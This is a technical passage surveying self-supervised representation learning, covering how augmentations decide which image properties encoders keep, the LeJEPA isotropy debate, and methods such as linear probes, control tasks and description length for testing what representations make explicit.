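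In the earlier example, the 64 images combine four shapes, four colours and four positions. Each view now keeps the shape, gets a random new colour, and has a 20% chance of getting a random new position. Among functions with mean zero, those of shape have an eigenvalue of 1 and those of colour have an eigenvalue of 0. For those of position, each view retains 80% of the original signal on average, so the eigenvalue is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

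An encoder output with variance 1 contributes a weighted average of eigenvalues to the objective, with more weight on the functions it resembles more. Because the outputs are uncorrelated, their total weight on any one function can't exceed 1. The best encoder therefore uses its *r* outputs to represent the *r* functions with the largest eigenvalues. Telling four shapes apart linearly takes three numbers, so with *r* = 3 the best encoder represents only shape. Replacing one of those outputs with a function of position would reduce its contribution from 1 to 0.64. As with many self-supervised losses, rotating the outputs doesn't change the objective, so the theory determines only which information the encoder keeps.

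Luthra and colleagues prove that a simplified prediction objective, in which a linear map predicts one view's vector from the other's, selects the same functions. The result therefore extends in idealised form to methods such as BYOL and I-JEPA, but not to pixel reconstruction.

### Recoverability

None of this depends on a later task, but recoverability, *B*, does. For a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally common, *B* is the sum, over the *r* whitened outputs, of the squared correlation between each output and the answer. This equals the share of the answer's variance that the best linear readout explains. In the example with three outputs, *B* is 1 for "Is the shape round?" and 0 for "Is the object on the left?". With 15 outputs, enough for every function that has an eigenvalue above zero, *B* rises to 0.64 for the question about position. It can't go higher, because a view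 doesn't reliably show where the object originally was. For a question about colour, *B* is 0 with either 3 or 15 outputs.

*B* also determines the geometry of the two classes. The class means lie at a squared distance of 4*B* from each other. Along the line that joins them, the total variance is 1, of which *B* comes from the difference between the means, so 1 − *B* remains within the classes. Over all *r* dimensions, the variance within the classes is *r* − *B*. Adding up the two classes and dividing by the squared distance gives

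directional variation = (1 − *B*)/(2*B*) and total variation = (*r* − *B*)/(2*B*).

Luthra and colleagues then bound the error of a classifier that picks the nearer class mean, when it estimates each mean from *m* labelled examples. The expected error is at most

1 − *B* + (*r* − *B*)/*m* + (1 − *B*)/(1 − *B* + 2*mB*).

With 16 outputs and 500 labelled examples per class, a well-preserved task and a poorly preserved one compare as follows:

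| | *B* = 0.9 | *B* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Directional variation | 0.056 | 2.0 |
| Total variation | 8.4 | 39.5 |
| Upper bound on error | 0.13 | 0.84 |

At *B* = 0.9, the images of a class are widely scattered overall but tightly grouped along the one direction the question depends on. A supervised network close to neural collapse would have little variation within a class in any direction. The scatter in the other 15 dimensions makes other tasks possible, each with its own direction.

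For *B* = 0.2 the bound is useless however many labels there are, because its first term alone is 0.8 and guessing gives an error of 0.5. Such a task can still be done better than by guessing, since a single yes-or-no feature that matches the right answer 72% of the time also has a *B* of about 0.2. The bound is loose for well-preserved tasks too. A yes-or-no feature with *B* = 0.9 is wrong less than 3% of the time, while the bound allows 13%. With 16 outputs, the bound falls below 0.5 only with at least 38 labelled examples per class.

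To test the theory, Luthra and colleagues used CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained W-MSE and VICReg encoders on the faces and also examined public VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA encoders trained on ImageNet. Recoverability differed greatly between attributes. For the easiest ones it approached 1 with a moderate number of outputs, while the average over all 40 stayed well below that. Error with few labels fell as *B* rose. They also used the W-MSE encoder to tell men from women, choosing the best number of outputs for each case. The bound on error was 0.490 with one labelled example per class, 0.223 with ten and 0.161 with 500. An earlier bound based on neural collapse was above 160 throughout, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

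They also estimated *B* on half of the data and used it to predict the directional variation in the other half. The predictions were accurate over more than two orders of magnitude, but this mainly confirms that the samples were large enough, because the formula holds for any whitened representation, including one from an untrained network. In a more demanding test, they estimated the stable functions from pairs of views, without labels, and checked whether these functions accounted for how recoverable each attribute was. For the encoders trained on ImageNet, the typical discrepancy was below 0.05. For the encoders trained on faces, good agreement was nearly guaranteed because the selected functions spanned almost the whole representation.

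### Augmentations as a choice of tasks

The augmentations people choose determine how stable each property is across views. Strong colour jitter makes colour unstable, so training tends to make the encoder discard it. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) measured this effect by varying the strength of the jitter. With stronger jitter, the representation kept less information about an image's colours, and accuracy at recognising flowers and food fell.

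Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, did the same kind of experiment with rotation. They trained a contrastive encoder on 100 ImageNet classes, then fitted a linear readout to predict which of four angles an image had been rotated by. Adding random rotation to the augmentations lowered the readout's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3% (chance is 25%). Object recognition accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%, so testing that alone would have missed most of the loss of rotation information.

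Their remedy was to train several heads on one shared encoder. One head learns to ignore every augmentation. Each of the others learns to ignore all but a different one, so the shared encoder has to keep information about all of them. With a head for rotation, accuracy was 65.2% at predicting the rotation angle and 80.2% at classifying objects. With heads for both colour and rotation, accuracy on a set of 1,010 species rose from 36.2% to 44.0%, but accuracy on the original 100 classes fell from 81.0% to 79.2%.

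The contrast is sharpest when two encoders have no augmentations in common. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, trained one ResNet-50 with only crops and flips, another with only colour jitter, greyscale and blur, and a third with the standard mixture of both. They froze the encoders and fitted linear readouts. Flower and object recognition are scored by accuracy, and locating the landmarks of a face by *R*², the share of the variance that the readout explains:

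| Task | Untrained network | Crops and flips | Colour and blur | Standard mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Face landmarks (300W) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Face landmarks (CelebA) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

An encoder trained to ignore colour was no better at recognising flowers than an untrained network, and one trained to ignore position was worse than an untrained network on one of the two landmark datasets. The standard mixture of augmentations is best at recognition but falls short on landmarks. Ericsson and Gouk suggest this is because researchers largely settled on these augmentations for their good results on recognition benchmarks. The labels of those benchmarks therefore influenced the training, even though the loss never used them.

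Encoders rarely lose a property altogether. On computer-generated scenes, Ericsson and Gouk used a nonlinear readout to recover the settings of each scene. For the colour of the lamp, *R*² was 0.91 for the encoder trained with crops and flips and 0.22 for the one trained with colour and blur. But the crops-and-flips encoder, which was trained to ignore position, still scored 0.84 to 0.91 on the object's coordinates, slightly below the other encoder's 0.91 to 0.97. Joining the vectors of all three encoders gave good results on nearly everything, including 0.81 on flowers and 0.65 on the 300W landmarks. Some of that comes from having a vector three times as long. Averaged over six tasks, the joined vectors scored 0.71, while three separately trained copies of the standard encoder scored 0.69.

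In newer work on more specialised data, Moummad and colleagues trained small networks on about 214,000 photographs of 4,271 plant species and classified new photographs by their nearest neighbours. With crops and flips alone, accuracy was 3.70%. A standard recipe that adds colour jitter, greyscale, blur and solarisation, which inverts the brighter pixels, raised it to 9.70%. Their best recipe replaced greyscale, blur and solarisation with geometric distortions and posterisation, which reduces the number of colour levels, and reached 10.35%. Putting greyscale back lowered this to 9.83%, and putting blur back lowered it to 8.76%. Accuracy is low throughout because the networks are small and there are many species, but the order makes sense if species differ in fine texture and colour. Choosing the recipe required species labels, so the encoder's design depends on the task even though its training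 loss does not.

Augmentations also matter for radio signals. *Self-supervised Radio Representation Learning* (2025) trained encoders on these signals and used a readout on the frozen features to estimate the direction a signal came from. The average error was 30.43 without augmentation. Randomly dropping antennas reduced it to 8.94, and setting parts of the signal to zero reduced it to 7.43.

*Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) presents a theorem for kernel models, a mathematically tractable class of learners. Given a desired representation, the paper derives augmentations that make a self-supervised objective produce it, up to changes that a linear readout can undo. In that setting, specifying the augmentations can have the same effect as specifying a target.

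Besides teaching a network to ignore some properties, augmentations can keep it from relying too heavily on others. In the plant experiments, the best recipe still included colour jitter, even though colour helps to identify plants. *Feature Dropout* (2022) argues more generally that the purpose of augmentation can't be to ignore colour, because practitioners could do that by converting every photograph to greyscale, and they don't because many tasks need colour. Xiao and colleagues give part of the explanation, which is that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without jitter a network can match them by colour alone and learn little else. Moderate jitter makes that shortcut unreliable without removing colour entirely.

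Stability alone also doesn't explain one of their control experiments, in which they rotated both views of a photograph by the same random angle. The reasoning behind the two-view operator implies that an encoder should be able to keep the angle, because the views share it. Yet accuracy on the angles rose only from 43.3% to 45.5%. The theory describes the best possible encoder under its assumptions, and real training may produce a different one.

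Cropping has more influence than the other augmentations. In *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026), cropping alone gave 55.3% on ImageNet, the full set of augmentations gave 70.7%, and the full set without cropping gave 33.8%. Most of what these encoders learn thus comes from recognising that two parts of a photograph belong together. This suits photographs with one main object, where nearly every crop shows some of it, but is less obviously suited to a task such as counting small objects in a crowded scene.

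### Equal variance as protection against an unknown task

The augmentations determine which information survives, but that information can still be spread over the vector in different ways. Two representations can contain the same features while one gives some of them much larger variance than others. Balestriero and LeCun argue that when the later task is unknown, the best distribution of vectors has equal variance in all directions.

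Balestriero and LeCun compare linear readouts from representations with the same features and the same total variance. They prove that whenever the variances of the directions differ, a readout trained with a penalty on large weights has a larger systematic error on some task than it would with equal variances. Readouts are usually trained with this penalty, which makes them more stable when labels are few. If a direction has variance *v*, and the penalty per labelled example is *p*, the readout recovers a fraction *v*/(*v* + *p*) of the signal in that direction. With two directions of variance 1 and a penalty of 0.1, it recovers 91% of the signal in each. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, it recovers 95% in the first direction and 50% in the second. The unequal variances therefore make the readout slightly better on a task that depends on the first direction and much worse on one that depends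 on the second.

They also prove that, without a penalty, unequal variances make the readout's weights vary more from one training sample to another. In the example, the total variance of the weights is more than five times as large. But rescaling the vector and refitting the weights doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalised linear readout, so the case for equal variance in linear readouts rests mostly on the penalty. For two kinds of nonlinear readout, nearest neighbours and kernel methods, they show that the isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, is the distribution that minimises a standard measure of systematic error for a given total variance.

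To train towards it, they add a term called SIGReg to an agreement loss. At each training step, SIGReg draws random directions, about a thousand in the recommended setting, and projects the batch of vectors onto each. It then measures how far each set of projected values is from a standard bell curve. A classical theorem guarantees that if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches. The full objective is

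(1 − *λ*) × disagreement between views + *λ* × SIGReg,

where the disagreement is the average squared distance between the vector of each view and the mean vector of the larger crops, and *λ* is about 0.05. The second term also prevents collapse, since identical vectors are nothing like a bell curve. The method, LeJEPA, therefore needs no teacher and no contrast with other photographs. It reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear readout, and its training loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with accuracy on later tasks, which lets engineers compare training runs without labels.

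The comparison holds the features fixed, so it covers only tasks that the retained features can express. If the augmentations have removed colour, no spread of variance will restore it. *LocaLeJEPA* (Tandon, Borgi and colleagues, 2026) also describes SIGReg as acting on the output of a projection head, while later readouts use the encoder's own vectors. The theorem is about the vectors that a readout uses, so it doesn't directly apply to the projection head's output.

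### Natural tasks are not worst cases

Tandon, Balestriero and colleagues state that the optimality is minimax, meaning that no other distribution has a lower error on its worst task. Das and Chaudhari object that the tasks people care about are not the worst ones, and are more likely to depend on object categories or other prominent structure in the data than on an arbitrary direction. In the two-direction example, if most real tasks depended on the direction with variance 1.9, the unequal representation would be the better choice.

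Das and Chaudhari also object that the training term, SIGReg, enforces its goal only weakly. They built batches of 256 vectors that should have filled 64 dimensions but lay entirely within 48, and the statistical test behind SIGReg accepted all of them as isotropic. It also accepted 90% of batches that filled only 32 dimensions. The test has to detect differences in the variance of the vectors' projections between directions, despite sampling noise. When vectors fill *r* of *d* dimensions, this signal is 2(*d* − *r*)/(*r*(*d* + 2)), which is about 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. The noise for a batch of 256 is about 0.008. A larger batch reduces the noise, but projecting onto more directions changes neither number. Das and Chaudhari had optimised these batches to pass the test, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce them. But they also found that the vectors of trained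 LeJEPA encoders effectively used far fewer dimensions than were available.

SIGReg also conflicts with the agreement term. SIGReg pushes the vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian, in which a vector's length is independent of its direction. The agreement term penalises the squared distance between two views, which grows with the square of the vectors' length. Suppose that at length 1 this squared distance is 0.1 for a clear photograph and 0.4 for an ambiguous one, and that one photograph must have vectors of length 2 and the other of length 1. The total penalty is 4 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 if the clear photograph has the longer vectors, and 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 1.7 if the ambiguous one does. The agreement term therefore favours short vectors for ambiguous images, such as a ferret half hidden behind something. These images tend to lie in particular directions, between the clusters of clear images, so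 the agreement term favours making length depend on direction.

Das and Chaudhari split the Gaussian target into three conditions, namely the right distribution of lengths, directions spread evenly over the sphere, and independence of length and direction. They trained vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes and averaged the accuracy of a linear readout over three runs:

| Term added to the agreement loss | Accuracy |
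|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% |
| Lengths, directions and independence | 79.98% |
| Lengths and directions only | 81.00% |

Enforcing Balestriero and LeCun's target more strictly raised the result from 78.92% to 79.98%, which supports the target. The further rise to 81.00% is evidence against one part of it, the independence of length and direction. Neither gain tests whether variances should be equal. Das and Chaudhari prove that, if the lengths and directions meet their conditions, the average squared size of the vectors along every principal direction stays within 2/√*d* of 1 (within 0.125 for their 256 dimensions). Their preferred representation therefore still has nearly equal variance in every direction, so this experiment isn't evidence for the argument that natural tasks would benefit from unequal variance, though that argument may well be right.

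A refined version of the term, PolarReg, reached 82.42% in the same setting. On the full ImageNet, with large networks and 100 passes through the data, it scored 77.2%, compared with 75.6% for LeJEPA. On other datasets, PolarReg was more accurate than LeJEPA for cars (66.3% vs. 57.3%) and pets (92.5% vs. 89.7%), but less accurate for flowers (86.2% vs. 91.2%).

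## How do researchers test what a representation makes explicit?

The accuracies of LeJEPA and PolarReg both come from a linear readout on a frozen encoder. Other readouts can give very different scores, and sometimes a different ranking, for the same encoders. A test result therefore depends on the encoder, the readout and the number of labels.

### From nearest neighbours to fine-tuning

*Evaluation Methods for Representation Learning* (Nozawa and Sato, 2022) divides the usual tests into those that train only a readout on a frozen encoder and those that also fine-tune the encoder. Tests with a frozen encoder differ in how much processing the readout does.

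Nearest neighbours, the simplest test, involves no training. To classify a photograph, it finds the labelled photographs with the most similar vectors and assigns their most common label. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* tries both the 10 and the 20 nearest and reports the better result. A high score shows that photographs of the same class lie close together, but the score can be low even when the vectors encode the class, because every component affects the distance, including those that encode lighting or background.

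The few-shot centroid test assigns each example to the class with the nearest average vector. It can succeed even if each class is widely scattered, because averaging cancels some of the irrelevant variation. Luthra and colleagues prove that when two classes are equally common and the vectors are whitened, the line joining the class means has the same direction as the weights of the best linear readout under squared error. With unlimited labels, the centroid test and the linear probe then place the boundary between the classes in the same position.

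A high linear-probe score shows that a weighted sum of the representation's components is enough to recover the property, given the labels used, though no single component may represent it. A low score can mean that the property is implicit or that the probe was given the wrong vector. A vision transformer produces one vector for each patch of the image and often a separate summary vector. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) fits one linear probe to the average of the patch vectors and another to the summary vector, and reports the higher score in its main results.

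An attention-based probe learns a query vector, takes its inner product with each patch vector, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. A linear classifier then receives the weighted average of the patches, so patches showing a mug, for example, can count for more than those showing the table. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) proposes a version with several queries and fewer parameters. With 768 numbers per patch and 32 queries, it needs about 25,000 parameters to compute the attention, compared with about 590,000 in a standard design. A high score shows that the information is available somewhere among the patches, but the probe helped locate it.

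A small nonlinear readout network can combine components in ways that no weighted sum can. But a large enough readout with plenty of labels can succeed even on raw pixels, so a high score is weaker evidence about the format of the representation. Zamir and colleagues kept their readout networks small for this reason.

Fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the encoder is. It usually gives the highest accuracy, but the property may have become explicit only during the extra training. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) estimates how much was there beforehand. The study tests whether language models can identify who did what to whom in a sentence, and computes

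(frozen score − random score) / (fine-tuned score − random score),

where the random score is that of an untrained network. If the three scores were 60, 10 and 85, the result would be 50/75, or two-thirds. The estimate is generous to the frozen model, because the study also retrains the vectors with which words enter the network.

How explicitly a model represents a relation before fine-tuning can predict how well it generalises afterwards. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measured how linearly ten language models represented each of 17 relations, then fine-tuned the models on those relations. The correlation between linearity beforehand and generalisation afterwards averaged 0.86 or 0.87 in each of three runs.

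### Usable information

According to the data processing inequality, no computation can increase the information that an input carries about a target. For any function *t*,

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

By this measure, raw pixels are always at least as good as any representation computed from them, so training an encoder achieves nothing. The measure ignores how much computation it takes to extract the information.

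Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this unlimited reader with a family of permitted readouts, *V*. Each readout *f* in the family takes a representation *z*, or no input at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible answer. The information that the family can use is

*I*_V(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y* | ∅) − *H*_V(*Y* | *Z*),

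where *H*_V(*Y* | *Z*) is the smallest average of −log₂ *f*[*z*](*y*) that any readout in the family can achieve.

Here *f*[*z*](*y*) is the probability that the readout gave to the correct answer. Its negative logarithm is a penalty in bits, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 for a probability of ½, and very large for a confident mistake. *H*_V(*Y* | ∅) is the smallest average penalty without the representation, when the readout must give the same probabilities every time. Subtracting the smallest average penalty with the representation gives the number of bits per answer that the representation saves. Xu and colleagues also require that a readout be free to ignore its input, so the result is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

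The earlier task of telling whether two binary properties differ shows how computation can increase usable information. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, and the family consists of logistic readouts, which use an S-shaped curve to convert a weighted sum into a probability. If the encoder outputs the two properties, the best logistic readout gives a probability of ½ every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the encoder compares the properties and outputs the answer, the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message likewise makes it more usable without adding information.

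The amount of usable information depends on the exact family of readouts allowed. If a readout may instead give one probability when the weighted sum is above a threshold and another when it is below, it can extract about 0.3 bits from the same two properties. For readouts that predict a number from a weighted sum and are scored by squared error, usable information is the share of variance explained multiplied by the variance of the answer. When the answers are equally common and coded as 1 and −1, this is the recoverability *B* of Luthra and colleagues.

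Researchers still measure usable information, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adopts the measure because it puts many different comparisons on one scale, in bits. However, the definition assumes that the best readout in the family is already known, so it doesn't account for how many labels are needed to find it.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe may recover a property because the representation makes it explicit or because the probe learned the task during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict the random tags, so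 a probe has to memorise them word by word.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo encodes parts of speech in an accessible form. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most common way of restraining probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

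Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe on both the real task and the control task.

One weakness of testing probes on random tags is the assumption that success must come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, because a representation that identifies the word already supplies the input a lookup table needs. The paper's prompting-based probe was the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

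A good control rules out the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The study therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The advantage averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

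Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. In the online version, the sender transmits a small first portion of the labels without any predictions. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next portion, repeating this until all the labels are sent. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a probe that learns quickly leads to a short message. In the variational version, the sender also transmits the probe's weights, so complicated rules lengthen the message.

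On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags. The online description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the lowest layer, which gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. The two versions of the measure agreed, and the results were stable across ten probe settings. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

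Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that most of these measures can be read from one curve, which plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of labels used to train it. Testing a probe trained on a given number of labels gives the height of the curve at that number. Mutual information corresponds to the height with unlimited labels, if the probe is flexible enough. Description length is the area under the curve up to a given number of labels.

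All of these measures except mutual information depend on how many labels the researcher has. Whitney and colleagues propose instead choosing an acceptable loss and counting the labels needed to reach it, a measure they call sample complexity. Their second measure, surplus description length, adds up the loss above the best possible level as the number of labels grows without limit.

Eastwood and colleagues plot loss against the capacity of the readout instead. Their explicitness score is

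*E* = 1 − *A* / [½ (*κ*_max − *κ*_min)(*ℓ*_base − *ℓ*_best)].

*A* is the area between the curve and the lowest loss this representation reaches. The bracket is the triangular area *A* would have if the loss fell in a straight line from a baseline *ℓ*_base to the best possible value *ℓ*_best as capacity rose from *κ*_min to *κ*_max. The score is 1 if the smallest readout does as well as any larger one, and 0 if the loss falls along that straight line.

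The explicitness score compares a representation with its own best result, so a representation can score high while containing little information about the factors. On the robot-arm photographs, autoencoders with 5 and 10 components scored 0.74 and 0.72 on explicitness. But their scores for informativeness, which measures how well the factors can be recovered with any readout tested, were 0.75 and 0.99.

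### Ten labels or ten thousand

An invented example, modelled on one by Whitney and colleagues, shows how far these measures can disagree. Photographs fall into 1,000 equally common groups, and the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about each photograph, with "yes" and "no" equally common. All the photographs in a group have the same answer, but the groups whose answer is "yes" follow no pattern.

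Encoder A outputs a single number that matches the right answer 90% of the time. In this example, its readout can use that number from the start, although in practice it would need a few labels. Encoder B outputs 1,000 numbers, with a 1 for the photograph's group and 0 for all the others. Its linear readout has to learn a separate weight for each group, so it is always right about groups in its training data and guesses on the rest.

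After *n* labels, the chance that a new photograph belongs to an unseen group is 0.999ⁿ. Each guess adds 1 bit of loss, so B's average loss is also 0.999ⁿ bits. A's loss stays at 0.469 bits, the uncertainty left by a prediction that is right 90% of the time.

| Measure | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 10 labels | 90% | 50.5% |
| Accuracy with 10,000 labels | 90% | almost 100% |
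| Mutual information with the answer | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Information usable by linear readouts | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Description length of 10 labels | 4.7 bits | 10 bits |
| Description length of 10,000 labels | 4,690 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.5 bits | 0 | 693 |
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 bits | never reached | 2,302 |
| Surplus description length | infinite | 1,000 bits |
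| Selectivity with 10,000 labels | about 40 points | about 0 points |
| Explicitness | 1 | 1 |

Encoder A has better accuracy and description length with 10 labels, and encoder B does with 10,000. The two have equal accuracy at about 1,600 labels and equal description length at about 1,770, so between those points B is more accurate but A has the shorter description length. B always scores higher on mutual information and usable information, because neither measure accounts for the number of labels needed to learn the readout.

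A has higher selectivity. B's readout does just as well on a control task that gives each group a random answer as it does on the real task, which shows that the readout is memorising. Selectivity helps researchers decide whether a representation encodes the answer, but an engineer with 10,000 labels would still choose B, because the engineer only needs the encoder that will make fewer mistakes.

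The encoders tie on explicitness because the smallest readout already recovers as much from each as a larger one could. If encoder B instead represented the group number as ten binary digits, the information would be the same, but a linear readout would do little better than chance, and B's explicitness score would fall.

### Rankings under different tests

The number of labels also changes how models rank in real comparisons. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested 40 genomic models on 100 tasks by fitting logistic readouts to frozen representations of DNA sequences. The score was a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The average score fell from 0.488 with all the labels to 0.253 with ten-shot training and 0.106 with one-shot training. In 8 of the 13 task categories, the best model with all the labels was not the best with ten-shot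 training.

Sometimes the leading scores were so close that a small change could reverse their order. On recognising coding DNA, the model GENERator-eukaryote-3B led MutBERT by 0.904 to 0.894 with all the labels, but MutBERT led by 0.748 to 0.694 in the ten-shot test. The change was larger for mouse enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that regulate genes. Omni-DNA-1B came first with 0.675 using all the labels but fell to 0.253 in the ten-shot test, while SPACE fell only from 0.618 to 0.379 and took the lead.

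Replacing the linear readout with a small nonlinear network left the rankings of the genomic models nearly unchanged. But Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, found that the rankings of nine speech models depended heavily on the readout, except on LibriSpeech, a standard speech-recognition dataset. Changing the readouts also improved average results by up to 46.5% on speaker verification and 27.3% on recognising what a user wants.

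One likely reason for the difference is that the two studies gave their readouts different inputs. Ledneva and colleagues averaged the vectors along each DNA sequence before applying either readout. For the task of recognising a user's intent, Zaiem and colleagues compared a linear readout of time-averaged vectors with a recurrent network that reads the vectors in order. The recurrent network can use information about order that averaging removes, and models may differ in how much of this information they contain.

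The most detailed comparison of evaluation methods for images is *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated 26 self-supervised encoders on ImageNet and 11 other datasets. On ImageNet, nearest neighbours and linear probes ranked the encoders almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99 once the features were normalised. Rankings from full fine-tuning agreed least with the others, with an average correlation of 0.79.

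Fine-tuning results on ImageNet also predicted results on other datasets poorly. For datasets with different categories from ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour ranking of encoders on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.96 with their nearest-neighbour ranking on the new data, compared with 0.62 for the ImageNet fine-tuning ranking. ImageNet fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.73 even with fine-tuned accuracy on these datasets, and the tests that needed less compute did better. Fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels best predicted fine-tuned results across the other datasets. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most of the other datasets are small, so an encoder trains on them for about as many steps as it does on a fraction of ImageNet.

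These correlations are averages over encoders of very different quality, so two encoders with similar scores can swap ranks even when the correlation is high. They also cover only classification. An engineer who plans to fine-tune on a few thousand labels would learn most from testing the encoders that way. In satellite imagery, for instance, *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) reports generally low linear-probe scores for pretrained models, but the image model DINOv3 scored 0.579 out of 1 when fine-tuned on all the labels and 0.525 when fine-tuned on 30% of them.

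### Why masked encoders gain more from fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning usually improves on a linear probe by more for masked-reconstruction encoders such as MAE than for contrastive encoders. The traditional explanation is that the features of masked-reconstruction encoders are powerful but nonlinear, because a multilayer decoder processes those features during training.

Where the information is located probably matters at least as much. A contrastive loss compares whole photographs, so the encoder has to gather what distinguishes them into a single vector. Masked reconstruction works patch by patch and doesn't require such a vector. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) uses an attention-based probe because its model never learns a single vector for the whole image.

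*Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) helps distinguish whether a linear probe does poorly because the information is encoded nonlinearly or because averaging the patch vectors obscures it. The study trained masked autoencoders on birdsong recordings and fitted several probes to the frozen features. A linear probe and a small nonlinear network both did poorly on the averaged patch vectors, while an attention-based probe on the separate patches did notably better. If nonlinearity were the main obstacle, the nonlinear network should have helped more. Averaging seems to have mixed the useful patches with the rest before either probe could use them. Fine-tuning can overcome this by training the encoder's attention layers to gather the relevant information.

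The scale of the features also affects test results. Marks and colleagues found that normalising the features before a linear or nearest-neighbour test had no significant effect for some encoders but greatly improved the results of others, especially masked ones. Fine-tuning can correct the scale if it runs for long enough.

They also argue that much of the apparent difference comes from the type of network. Masked encoders are mostly vision transformers, while many contrastive ones are convolutional networks. Their study includes transformer and convolutional versions of DINO and MoCo-v3, two methods that don't use reconstruction. For both methods, the transformer had higher fine-tuned accuracy relative to its linear-probe accuracy than the convolutional network did. This shows that architecture matters, but two methods are too few to show that it explains most of the gap. Ruling out an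 effect of masking would also require training the same transformer with and without it.

### Decodable but unused

A successful probe shows that information is usable, in Baker and colleagues' terms, but not that the network uses it. It also doesn't show which property the state encodes. For example, a neuron in V1 that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and an element of texture. Probes for all three could succeed, regardless of which one later stages of the brain rely on.

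To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers must change the network's internal state and observe the effect on its output. Suppose a probe can read an object's position from a network trained to name shapes. If researchers altered the part of the vector that encodes position and the predicted shape never changed, position would be decodable but unused for that task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the probes' labels record whether patching in a state recovered the answer. This intervention shows that some of the states affect the output. To show that the model relies on the particular feature a probe has found, researchers would have to change that feature while leaving the rest of the state unchanged.

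## Which transfers better, features trained with labels or without?

Training with labels doesn't reward a network for keeping information that varies within a class, and self-supervised methods tend to lose whatever their augmentations change. We might therefore expect label-trained encoders to do better on tasks that resemble the one they were trained on, and self-supervised encoders on most others. Comparisons since 2020 mostly fit this pattern. But few of them change only whether labels are used, and the other differences between the encoders are sometimes large enough to explain the result.

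### Comparisons on ImageNet

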